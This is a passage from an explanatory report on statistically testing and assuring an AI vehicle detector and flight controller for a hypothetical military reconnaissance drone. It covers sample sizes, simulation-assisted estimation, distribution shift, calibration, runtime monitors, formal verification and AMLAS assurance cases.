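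Defence rules leave these choices to each project. DOT&E has no default for acceptable risk. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manual for AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test dataset that developers never see, but does not set its size or a confidence level. The manual also allows synthetic data in that dataset. A test plan for the drone should therefore state that the 299 vehicles must be real, because a supplier could otherwise reach that number with rendered ones.

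### Four conditions at once

The drone must meet its limits by day and by night, in open and in built-up terrain. Testing each combination separately takes $4\times299=1{,}196$ clean civilian encounters. This is enough to keep the consumer risk at 5 per cent if the project fields the drone only when it passes all four tests, because a detector that is over the limit in, for example, towns at night must still pass the test for that combination.

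The calculation changes if the project will approve the drone for whichever conditions it passes, because there are then four chances to approve it wrongly. For a detector at the limit in all four, the chance of at least one wrong approval is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19 per cent. Testers can restore joint 95 per cent confidence by dividing the permitted 5 per cent risk among the four tests, which leaves 1.25 per cent each:

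$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.99}=436.01$$

That makes 437 encounters per condition and 1,748 in all. If the joint claim also covers the four limits on misses, the risk must be divided among eight tests, and each condition needs 505 civilian and 49 armoured vehicles.

Even a very good detector, with a true false-mark rate of 0.1 per cent, has only a 30 per cent chance of completing 1,196 encounters without a false mark. If the plan allows one false mark in each condition and runs 473 encounters per condition, the chance of passing rises to 71 per cent. This takes 696 more encounters, but running them is probably cheaper than rejecting a good detector and starting again.

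Stricter limits soon require many more tests. An operator who wants nine in ten marks to be right in ordinary traffic needs a false-mark rate of about 0.05 per cent. Demonstrating that rate requires 5,990 clean encounters per condition, or nearly 24,000 altogether.

Rare vehicles need separate tests, because a random sample may not include them. If one civilian vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, 22 per cent of random samples of 299 vehicles will contain no ambulances. To show that the detector marks at most 1 per cent of ambulances, testers will have to stage 299 encounters with them.

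### Video frames are not separate tests

A camera can record 20 or more frames of a bus in one second, so 299 frames without a false mark are easy to collect. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if the detector doesn't mark the bus in one, it probably won't mark it in the next.

Statisticians measure the loss with the correlation $r$ between results from the same group, here the frames of one encounter. With $m$ frames per encounter, $N$ frames carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

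$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With 20 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.8, the denominator is 16.2, so 299 frames count as only about 18 independent trials. If none of those 18 trials produces a false mark, the test shows only that the false-mark rate is below about 15 per cent. The formula is exact for the uncertainty of an average and a rough guide for a zero-failure test, but the reduction it gives is on the right scale, since the 299 frames show only about 15 vehicles.

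Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no errors, because every result is the same. They have to use a value from earlier tests that had errors, or avoid needing one by counting vehicles, as the drone's criteria do.

Counting vehicles still leaves some dependence, because vehicles filmed on the same flight share the same light, haze and height. Suppose the team collects 300 encounters on six flights, 50 per flight, and results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.05. The 300 encounters then give as much information as about 87 independent ones, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate of at most 3.4 per cent. Spread over 30 flights, with ten vehicles per flight, they are equivalent to about 207. A team with a fixed budget should therefore prefer many short flights on different days to a few long ones over a busy road, even though the long ones fill the quota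 sooner.

### Using simulation to save live trials

Most projects can't afford thousands of live trials, but simulated trials cost little. Control variates are a better way to combine the two than averaging, because a million biased simulated trials would swamp a hundred live ones in an average. The method takes its estimate from the live trials and uses the simulated ones to make it more precise.

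Take the drone's controller, which should keep it close to a planned route. The team makes 40 live flights under conditions chosen at random from those expected in service. For each flight it also runs the simulator with the same route and measured wind, which gives 40 pairs. It then runs the simulator 10,000 more times under conditions from the same mix. The estimate of the drone's average deviation is:

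$$\hat\mu=\bar Y+b\,(\bar S_{\text{all}}-\bar S_{\text{pairs}})$$

Suppose the live flights average $\bar Y = 1.60$ metres, the simulator's average for the same flights is $\bar S_{\text{pairs}} = 1.45$ metres, and its average over the 10,000 extra runs is $\bar S_{\text{all}} = 1.35$ metres. The simulated results suggest that the 40 live flights happened to be harder than usual, by $1.45 - 1.35 = 0.10$ metres. With $b = 0.8$, the team lowers its live average by $0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.08$ metres, to 1.52 metres.

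The simulator is 0.15 metres too optimistic about the 40 flights, but this does no harm, because a constant error cancels when the team subtracts one simulated average from the other. What matters is whether the simulator can tell hard flights from easy ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study by the chipmaker NVIDIA, give the variance with the best choice of $b$:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\Big)$$

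Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single live result, $n$ the number of pairs, $k$ the number of extra simulated runs, and $\rho$ the correlation between live and simulated results. As $k$ grows very large, the term in brackets approaches $1-\rho^2$.

| Correlation | Remaining variance | Value of one live trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |

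With a correlation of 0.7, each live flight provides about as much information as two would without simulation. If single flights vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the uncertainty of the 40-flight average shrinks from about ±0.13 metres to ±0.09. More simulation can't reduce it further, because $n$ still divides the whole expression. To halve the remaining uncertainty, the team needs a better simulator or four times as many flights.

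Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea with $b$ fixed at 1. The estimate is the simulated average plus the average live-minus-simulated difference in the pairs, here $1.35+0.15=1.50$ metres. Statisticians developed the method to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions.

### How much simulation has saved so far

In NVIDIA's best result, Luo and colleagues estimated how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 paired recordings and 781 extra simulated ones. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real recordings for the same precision. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995 because the simulator rebuilt scenes from logs of actual drives. A military team can rebuild scenes this way for a road it has filmed, but not for an attack that hasn't happened.

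The study's other robot, a four-legged machine, more closely resembles a military control system. Its policy was trained by trial and error in simulation, and the researchers measured how well it followed speed commands in 200 live trials. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so control variates reduced the variance by less than half a per cent. A learned correction, which used some of the live trials to predict real results from simulated ones, increased the reduction to about 6 per cent. A simulator can evidently be good enough to train a working robot but nearly useless for predicting which trials will go badly.

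*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.72, the method saved a little over 25 per cent of live trials. At a correlation of 0.59 it saved over 20 per cent, and at about −0.05 it saved none. The formula above gives a saving of about half at 0.72. The measured saving was smaller partly because the study fixed $b$ at 1 and partly because it used more cautious confidence intervals, which are valid for any number of trials.

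That caution is needed because, according to Badithela and colleagues, the usual control-variate intervals rely on a variance estimated from the pairs, which can be too low when there are few of them. In their experiments between two simulators, where they could check the answer, such intervals could contain the true value less often than claimed, and adding simulated trials could make this worse. "Each live trial counts for two" is therefore a planning figure, and a project with only 20 or 30 pairs should expect each live trial to count for less.

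### When the sample doesn't match the mission

All these methods assume that the live and simulated trials are independent samples from the conditions the system will face in service. The policy and the simulator must also stay the same throughout. The robotics paper *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) samples correctly, first drawing a full list of test scenes and then selecting at random which of them to try on the real robot. Test ranges rarely select trials at random. They fly when the weather permits, and a simulator is most likely to be wrong about the conditions on the days they cancel.

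The wind trials of the drone's controller show how testing in only one condition can bias the estimate. The simulator's prediction was 0.1 metres too low in a wind of 2 metres per second and 1.4 metres too low at 10. Suppose half of all missions take place in each wind, but the team makes its paired flights only in the lighter one. The simulated average across missions is 1.55 metres, and the paired flights add a correction of 0.1, which gives an estimate of 1.65. The true average is 2.3. Another thousand flights in the lighter wind would narrow the confidence interval but not correct the error.

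If the live flights include both winds but in the wrong proportions, the team can correct the estimate by weighting the flights to match the missions, but weighting can't make up for a wind in which nobody has flown. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their method, that developers tend to collect more data from interesting or dangerous scenes than from ordinary ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a more pessimistic view of AI in general, listing sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests.

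Some newer methods depend less on paired real and simulated runs. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to predict real results from descriptions of the trials, and uses its predictions in place of matched simulator runs. In one experiment, it used results from one region to make an estimate for another more precise. This could help a project whose old test footage has no simulated counterpart, although the network still needs real results to learn from.

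None of this does much to reduce the real testing needed to check the drone's limit on false marks. If false marks occur in 1 per cent of encounters both in the field and in simulation, a correlation of 0.7 means that about seven in ten of those in the field also appear in simulation, on the same vehicles. A detector at the limit makes about three false marks in 299 encounters, far too few to measure such a correlation, and a clean run has none. The team can use simulation to look for vehicles that cause false marks, but it still needs the 299 real encounters.

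### Rare failures

Suppose that in the simulator a violent gust hits one flight in 10,000, and the drone crashes in half of those gusts. The crash rate is 1 in 20,000. Simulating 100,000 ordinary flights would produce about five crashes, too few for a precise estimate. Importance sampling makes the dangerous condition common and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of condition $x$ in service and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulated test, each crash counts with weight $p/q$:

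$$\hat P_{\text{crash}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[\text{crash}_j]\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

The team puts a gust into half of 1,000 runs and sees about 250 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimated crash rate is $250\times0.0002/1{,}000$, which is again 1 in 20,000. Ordinary simulation would need almost 7 million runs to be as precise.

That precision doesn't show that the simulator is right. If gusts actually hit one flight in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times higher than the estimate. If real gusts break the drone in nine cases out of ten, the estimate is also too low, and the confidence interval doesn't account for either error. A cause of crashes that nobody put into the simulator, such as ice on the propellers, isn't counted at all. Developers have also used importance sampling to estimate the safety of self-driving cars, and Badithela and colleagues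 point out that the resulting guarantees can be biased because the real mix of environments is hard to model.

A team can reduce this dependence by measuring the two parts separately. Weather records show how often such gusts occur. To measure the drone's response, the team flies the drone in real gusts, either sought out or created with large fans. If 29 such flights end without a crash, the crash rate in gusts is at most 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At one gust per 10,000 flights, that limits crashes caused by gusts to 1 in 100,000 flights. Showing the same limit with ordinary flights would take about 300,000 of them.

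This works for gusts because nature supplies a stable frequency. It doesn't work for enemy tactics, which become more common if they succeed.

### Stopping a test early

A plan with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them if the answer becomes clear early. In a sequential test, the team reassesses the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough to conclude that the system is reliable enough or that it isn't. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) includes the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, with a system's failure rate as the example.

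For the drone's limit on misses, the team might define a bad detector as one that misses 10 per cent of armoured vehicles and a good one as missing 2 per cent. After $n$ vehicles and $x$ misses, it calculates how much better the bad detector explains the results:

$$\Lambda=x\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02}+(n-x)\ln\frac{0.90}{0.98}$$

Every miss adds 1.61 to $\Lambda$ and every detection subtracts 0.085. With a consumer risk of 5 per cent and a producer risk of 10 per cent, the team accepts the detector when $\Lambda$ falls to $\ln(0.05/0.90)=-2.89$ and rejects it when $\Lambda$ reaches $\ln(0.95/0.10)=2.25$.

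A detector that misses nothing passes after 34 vehicles, and each miss adds about 20 more. A detector fails as soon as it misses two of the first 13 vehicles. On average, the test takes roughly 45 to 50 vehicles for a good detector and about 25 for a bad one. The shortest test with a fixed number of vehicles and the same risks of error takes 76 vehicles and allows three misses.

Stopping early can leave conditions untested, since the first 34 vehicles may all come from one sunny morning. To avoid this, the team can run the trials in blocks that each contain every condition and stop only at the end of a block. It must also set the stopping rule in advance. SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British manual on the reliability of defence systems, covers fixed and sequential plans whose parameters the customer and supplier agree on.

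### Whether simulation can count as prior evidence

A Bayesian plan begins with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the team starts by treating every false-mark rate as equally likely, then after $n$ encounters without a false mark, the probability that the true rate is at most 1 per cent is $1-0.99^{n+1}$. This probability first exceeds 95 per cent at 298 encounters, one fewer than the zero-failure rule requires.

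The large reductions in testing come from more informative priors. *Bayesian Reliability* (Wilson and Fronczyk, 2016), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, recommends drawing on expert judgement or similar systems when testing is limited. Ignoring years of development tests is wasteful and can make a project reject a good system because its final test was short. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* also accepts simulation as a source, provided the plan records the simulation's origin and quality.

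DOT&E's guidance on test planning gives an example of how Bayesian methods can shorten testing. With one failure allowed and a consumer risk of 10 per cent, a classical test of a vehicle takes 7,780 miles and has a producer risk of 58 per cent. The Bayesian test takes 2,940 miles and has a producer risk of 5 per cent.

The comparison is less favourable to the Bayesian plan than it looks. The classical figure implies a requirement of about 2,000 miles between failures. A vehicle that averages only 1,500 has about a 3 per cent chance of passing the classical test, but a 42 per cent chance of passing the Bayesian one. The Bayesian plan's calculated consumer risk is still low because its prior treats such a vehicle as unlikely, so the plan doesn't protect the buyer if the prior is wrong.

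With a prior from simulation, everything depends on how much each simulated trial counts. Suppose the drone's detector has passed 1,000 simulated encounters without a false mark. If each is worth a tenth of a real one, the project needs 198 live encounters. At a fifth it needs 98, and at three tenths it needs none. No formula supplies the right fraction. DOT&E warns against priors that allow "virtually no learning" from operational tests, and asks for a check of how far the conclusion changes with the prior. (The Pentagon replaced the guidebook series to which both DOT&E notes belong with the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024). The reasoning still holds, but a test plan should cite the newer manual.)

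Priors are easiest to justify when they come from live tests of the same parts, such as a motor that has already run for thousands of hours. They are hardest to justify for a policy tested in the simulator that trained it, because training favours behaviour that the simulator overrates, and a thousand simulated successes may all reflect the same error. Paired trials are a fairer way to use the simulator when estimating average performance, because they measure how well simulated results predict live ones. For rare failures, the pairs contain too few errors to measure this, so a reviewer should ask how many live trials the plan would require if the simulated ones counted for nothing.

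## Testing behaviour outside the training conditions

A detector can pass every test of its error rate and still fail in a way nobody foresaw, because the rate measures how often it makes mistakes, not why. Suppose two detectors each falsely mark 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. One makes its mistakes at random. The other marks every vehicle with a ladder on its roof, which is one in a hundred, and no others. On a second pass, the random detector will probably correct a mistake, but the other will repeat it. If a convoy of electricity repair vans carrying ladders drives by, the second detector will mark all of them. An operator who knows about the ladders can foresee nearly all of these mistakes.

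The average may also be badly wrong for new conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that a US Air Force targeting algorithm that seemed to be right 90 per cent of the time was right only about 25 per cent of the time. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in the article, blames such failures on training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Similar cases may exist, but Cummings (2026) notes that militaries are not open about how their AI performs.

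### How battlefield data depart from training data

In *Known Unknowns*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. These conditions are hard to meet in war, where smoke can hide part of a vehicle, a cracked lens can distort the image, and the enemy may deliberately supply false signals. Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", because people can be sure that some will happen without knowing which.

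Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example from the study. In a video from October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company showed off software that was said to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

In UNIDIR's announcement (2021), Holland Michel describes the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for some of them, since testing that software on a few trees could have revealed the mistake. But testers can't count the failures they haven't found. They can only find some of them and limit the damage from the rest.

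### Changing one factor until performance breaks

The simplest way to look for failures is to start with scenes that the detector handles well and change one condition in steps. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this using synthetic data as a probe.

For the hypothetical reconnaissance drone, a tester might render 200 armoured vehicles and gradually thicken the fog. If the detector misses 4 per cent of them at a visibility of 1,000 metres, 9 per cent at 500 and 35 per cent at 300, it exceeds its 10 per cent limit for misses between 500 and 300 metres. The team can then film mainly on days with about that visibility, to check whether the detector also crosses the limit there in real footage.

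Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured such a decline on real radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Shaya trained networks at some downward viewing angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per type. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

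Accuracy was even lower when only some vehicle types lacked training images from the test angle. With a 45-degree gap, networks recognised 22.4 per cent of the images when no type had training images from that angle. When 30 types had them and 10 did not, accuracy on those 10 fell to 9.0 per cent, and the networks misidentified nearly 90 per cent of the images of those 10 as one of the other 30. A project could cause this problem by simulating some enemy vehicles from every angle and leaving others for later.

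Testing one factor at a time misses failures that occur only when two conditions combine, so testers should also vary factors in pairs. They should also test the effects of enemy action by varying how much of a vehicle is concealed, how many decoys a scene contains, and how long jamming interrupts a radio or navigation signal. Each needs its own metric because concealment mainly causes misses, decoys lead the detector to mark false targets that waste the operator's time, and jamming can cut the drone off from its operator even when the detector works perfectly. These tests don't replace the staged trials against people who are trying to fool the drone.

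### Searching a simulator for failures

Testers who choose every change themselves will try only what occurs to them. A search program can try many more combinations. One method is adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning program disturbs the system under test, for example with bad weather, sensor noise or another craft's movements. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains, the aim is to find the most likely failures as well as to find some. With $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$ and $p(x_t)$ for its probability, the program looks for:

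$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{such that the system fails}$$

Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, and a drone crashes after either one gust of 10 metres per second and three calm moments or four consecutive gusts of 4 metres per second. The second sequence is about 90 times more probable, so the search should return that one. Testers who tried only single large gusts would miss it. Researchers used an early version of the method to find the most likely sequences of events leading to a mid-air collision for aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system.

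Simulated runs that end well can also help testers find failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that picks out near misses in failure-free runs of self-driving software and makes small changes to the simulation around them. Many of the near misses then became failures.

Subset simulation estimates how often a rare failure occurs by breaking it into a series of more likely steps. Suppose one flight in ten comes within 20 metres of a hillside, one in ten of those within 10 metres, one in ten of those within 3 metres, and one in ten of those hits it. The crash rate is then $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per step, the estimate takes about 4,000 runs, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would probably include no crash. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, reports that practitioners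 already use similar techniques but name the large number of factors in a scenario as a key limitation.

A search that finds no failures shows only that one program found none in one simulator. A search can also exploit the simulator's errors, as training does, and report a crash that real physics would prevent. Testers should reproduce important failures on the real system where that is safe, and otherwise check the simulated physics that led to them.

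### Checking for reliance on artefacts

A detector may fail in a new place because it never learned what the vehicles look like. Testers can check for this by removing the vehicle from an image, or by keeping the vehicle and changing everything else.

Shaya blanked out the centre of the images in MSTAR, the standard collection of real radar images, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. This proves that the ground contains clues to the vehicle's identity, but not that a network trained on whole images uses them, since this network had nothing else to learn from.

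Testing a network in scenes it wasn't trained on gives better evidence. On the collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network trained in two simple scenes was 96.8 per cent accurate on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in three cluttered ones. When Shaya hid everything except a square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background was evidently misleading the network, but hiding most of it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Some ground was still visible inside the squares, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining loss has another cause.

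Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, had already used Shapley values to measure the problem on MSTAR. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's score when that region is added to different combinations of the other regions. A high value for the ground means the classifier relies on it.

For a detector trained on rendered images, testers can swap vehicles and backgrounds between rendered and real pictures. The results below are invented.

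| Vehicle | Background | Vehicles detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered | Rendered | 95% |
| Rendered | Real | 93% |
| Real | Rendered | 62% |
| Real | Real | 60% |

Changing the background lowers the score by 2 points and changing the vehicle lowers it by 33, so the developers should improve their vehicle models before they work on the scenery. Testers have to cut out and paste every vehicle, even those that go back into their original picture, because otherwise the pasted borders will affect only some rows of the results.

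A similar swap works for textures. If the detector marks a bus rendered with a tank's paint and mud as armoured, it is relying more on surfaces than on shape.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Most detectors give each detection a confidence score, which an operator may use to decide which detections to check. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Detections with a score of 0.8, for example, should be correct about 80 per cent of the time, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains.

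Suppose a detector assigns 95 per cent confidence to each of 200 detections on real images, but only 160 of them, or 80 per cent, are correct. An operator who relies on the stated confidence will expect about 10 mistakes and get 40. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 15-point gap, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for 160 correct detections out of 200 runs from about 74 to 86 per cent.

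The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ detections into bands of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in band $b$. If the same test includes 800 lower-confidence detections with no gap, the error is only $0.2\times15=3$ points. A test report should therefore give the gap for each band, particularly the highest, where operators are least likely to check.

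A network that is well calibrated on one dataset is often poorly calibrated on another. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), the calibration error of a digit-reading network rose from 1.54 to 16.2 when it moved from two collections of digit images to a third. Developers can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With two classes, dividing by about 2.1 lowers a confidence of 95 per cent to 80 per cent. But developers choose the constant using tuning data, so if all of that data is synthetic, the corrected probabilities will be right for synthetic images but may still be wrong in the field.

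Calibration also doesn't cover vehicles that the detector misses, because they have no confidence figure. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites one study in which a detector's errors in unfamiliar conditions were mostly missed objects, and another in which recalibration improved the confidence figures in fog but the detector still located objects less well.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

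Some systems include a separate program that raises an alarm when an image looks too different from the training data. A common version takes the features that the detector extracts from an image, $z$, and measures their distance from the average of the training images, $\mu$:

$$d^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary, so a difference counts for more if the training images rarely show it. The team chooses a threshold for $d$, perhaps one that 5 per cent of familiar images exceed.

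Suppose the drone records 10,000 scenes, of which 200 (2 per cent) are novel. A monitor that detects 80 per cent of the novel scenes flags 160 and misses 40. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 familiar scenes, it raises 490 false alarms. About a quarter of the 650 alarms are then correct, and checking them all at 20 seconds each takes the operator more than three and a half hours.

A higher threshold would reduce the operator's work but miss more novel scenes. If it cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent and caught only half of the novel scenes, the operator would get 198 alarms, about half of them correct, and 100 novel scenes would be missed. The right threshold depends on how much harm the detector does in a novel scene, and it may do none, because unfamiliar images don't always lead to mistakes.

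Synthetic training data make the monitor's alarm threshold harder to set. A monitor trained only on clean renderings may flag every real image as novel. If the team then raises the threshold until the alarms stop, the monitor may also miss images it should flag.

The opposite fault is a threshold that lets real failures through. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) tested a method that gives a set of possible positions and orientations for a spacecraft, which should contain the true answer at a rate the user specifies. With thresholds set using synthetic images, the method met a specified rate of 95 per cent on real images. At less demanding settings it fell far short, and the sets contained the true answer as little as 1.5 per cent of the time. At one setting, the method missed failures in 43.5 per cent of the images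 in one real test set.

The team should set the threshold on ordinary real footage, then test the monitor on kinds of novelty that nobody used to tune it, because a monitor tuned to detect fog may not detect snow.

### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Some runtime monitors check for unfamiliar images. Others check simpler quantities, such as height, battery charge or the age of the last position reading, and some of these need no learning. Shaya suggests a radar monitor that uses the viewing angle, which the system already has. For each candidate vehicle, it would look up the nearest angle in the system's library and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This would help with the vehicles that lacked images from the test angle, which the networks usually misidentified instead of reporting as unknown.

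When a monitor detects a problem, a fallback has to take over. The drone's detector can fall back to showing the operator the picture without the mark. Its flight controller can fall back to a short hand-written program that levels the aircraft, slows it down and holds position. This program must be safe, and simple enough for engineers to check by ordinary methods, but it doesn't have to fly well.

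The monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work. If the drone flies at speed $v$, the switch takes a time $t$ and the fallback slows it at a rate $a$, it needs this much room to stop:

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs $10+50=60$ metres to stop. A monitor that acts 40 metres from a no-fly boundary is therefore too late, even if it detects the problem every time.

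A monitor can also fail together with the system it monitors. If both rely on the same satellite signal, jamming may cause both to fail, and a fallback that uses satellite navigation to fly home will go the wrong way. Testers should activate the fallback in the conditions likely to trigger it, including a lost signal, strong wind and low battery, and record whether the drone reaches a safe state.

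### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a defined region, which may contain far more inputs than anyone could test. For an image $x_0$, the statement is usually that the network gives the right class for every image $x$ whose pixels all satisfy:

$$|x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\epsilon$$

Many verification tools calculate the range of possible values at each layer. If a neuron computes $\max(0,\,2a-b)$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must lie between 0.6 and 1.1. If the final ranges guarantee that the right class has the highest score, the tool has proved the statement. If they are too wide to show this, the tool can split the region and try again. It may also find a counterexample.

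VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares neural network verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues described neural network verification as an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues did so again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). In 2026, the best of 13 tools settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

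That is 94 per cent, but the participants voted on which problem sets to include, so a defence project shouldn't expect the same success. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, also gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A project that relies on a proof should check it with a second tool.

The tools are most useful for small networks with few inputs. One set of problems covers 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. In another, the tool must determine whether a control system that starts in any safe state within a bounded region will remain safe. Two to six quantities describe the state. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of the winning 2025 tool reported that a new technique could more than halve the running time for some proofs that a controller is stable. For the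 drone, a tool might prove that the controller never commands a climb near the height limit at any speed and tilt in a stated range.

Such a proof depends on the model of the aircraft. In the competition's quadcopter problem, a small network stands in for the real flight physics. If the network models gusts incorrectly, the proof doesn't apply to the real quadcopter, even though it is still correct for the model.

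For images, the regions are tiny. In one problem set, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a network was right on 83.5 per cent of small everyday pictures, but the tool could prove that it stayed right on only 66.0 per cent when every pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels was right on 57.2 per cent, and the tool could prove that it stayed right under those changes on 35.5 per cent.

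Formal verification can't prove that the drone's detector will recognise tanks in fog or cope with a vehicle its developers never imagined, because nobody has a formula that includes every picture of a tank in fog and excludes every picture of a bus.

### What operators learn from synthetic demonstrations

Operators can catch some failures that tests and monitors miss, but only if they know when to be suspicious. Soldiers can watch for a mistake that appeared in testing, such as the system confusing trees with people, but according to Popular Science, they have no reason to suspect one that never appeared, such as an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of radiators for a group of people.

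People who have seen only synthetic demonstrations know only the mistakes that the simulator reproduces. They may learn to distrust the detector in simulated fog but never see how it performs with a dirty lens. If its confidence figures were accurate in the demonstrations, they may also trust detections marked 95 per cent confident in the field when only 80 per cent of them are correct.

It is hard to say how much this matters, because there is little public evidence on how operators perform after such training. A project can measure the effect by training one group on synthetic demonstrations and another on real recordings that include the detector's mistakes, then having both groups judge the same new marks from real footage. The test has to count correct marks kept as well as false marks rejected, because otherwise a group that rejected every mark would get a perfect score.

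Training operators on synthetic demonstrations could make their reports much less accurate. In the earlier example, the drone produced 45 correct marks and 100 false ones. The operator rejected 90 of the false marks, so 82 per cent of the reports sent were right. If operators trained on synthetic demonstrations rejected only 40, 60 false marks would remain and only 43 per cent of the reports would be right.

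As in the drone's other operator trials, the participants should be ordinary users. An article in Ethik und Militär argues that nobody can assess a weapon's reliability without considering who uses it and in what context. Engineers who built the detector will know its weaknesses better than a soldier who is new to it.

Operators also need to know what the testers found. The Army War College lists calibration and performance across contexts among the possible grounds for trusting a targeting aid. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy proposal, would require suppliers to document known failure modes and suitable uses before they win a contract. It describes brittleness as a design problem, not an operator problem. That is fair, since training operators will not make a poor detector recognise a bus. But a soldier who has seen real pictures of the detector's mistakes has a better chance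 of rejecting the next one.

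## Deciding whether to deploy, within what limits, and when to test again

At the end of testing, a project has dataset audits, error counts, simulator reports and a list of known failures. Someone must then decide whether this evidence justifies fielding the system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning in a structured written argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a claim precise enough to dispute, explains why the evidence supports it, and lists what the evidence does not yet show.

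### Building the case with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides the work into six stages. At each stage the team fills in a standard argument and attaches its evidence. For the hypothetical reconnaissance drone, the result might look like this:

| Stage | What the team argues | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
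| Scope | The detector only advises an operator | System design, operating instructions | Units may pass marks straight to artillery |
| Requirements | The limits on misses and false marks are strict enough for that role | Traffic estimates, operator trials | Traffic changes when civilians flee |
| Data | The images cover the operating conditions | Coverage table, provenance records | No snow |
| Learning | The developers had good reasons for their choice of network and training | Training logs, tuning scores | Few real night images for tuning |
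| Verification | The detector meets its limits on vehicles it has never seen | Held-out real test set | Only 12 ambulances |
| Deployment | It works equally well on the drone's own computer | Flight tests | No flights under heavy jamming |

AMLAS covers only the safety of the machine-learning component. The team therefore has to add the legal duties as requirements and make a wider case that covers the aircraft, the radio link and the operator.

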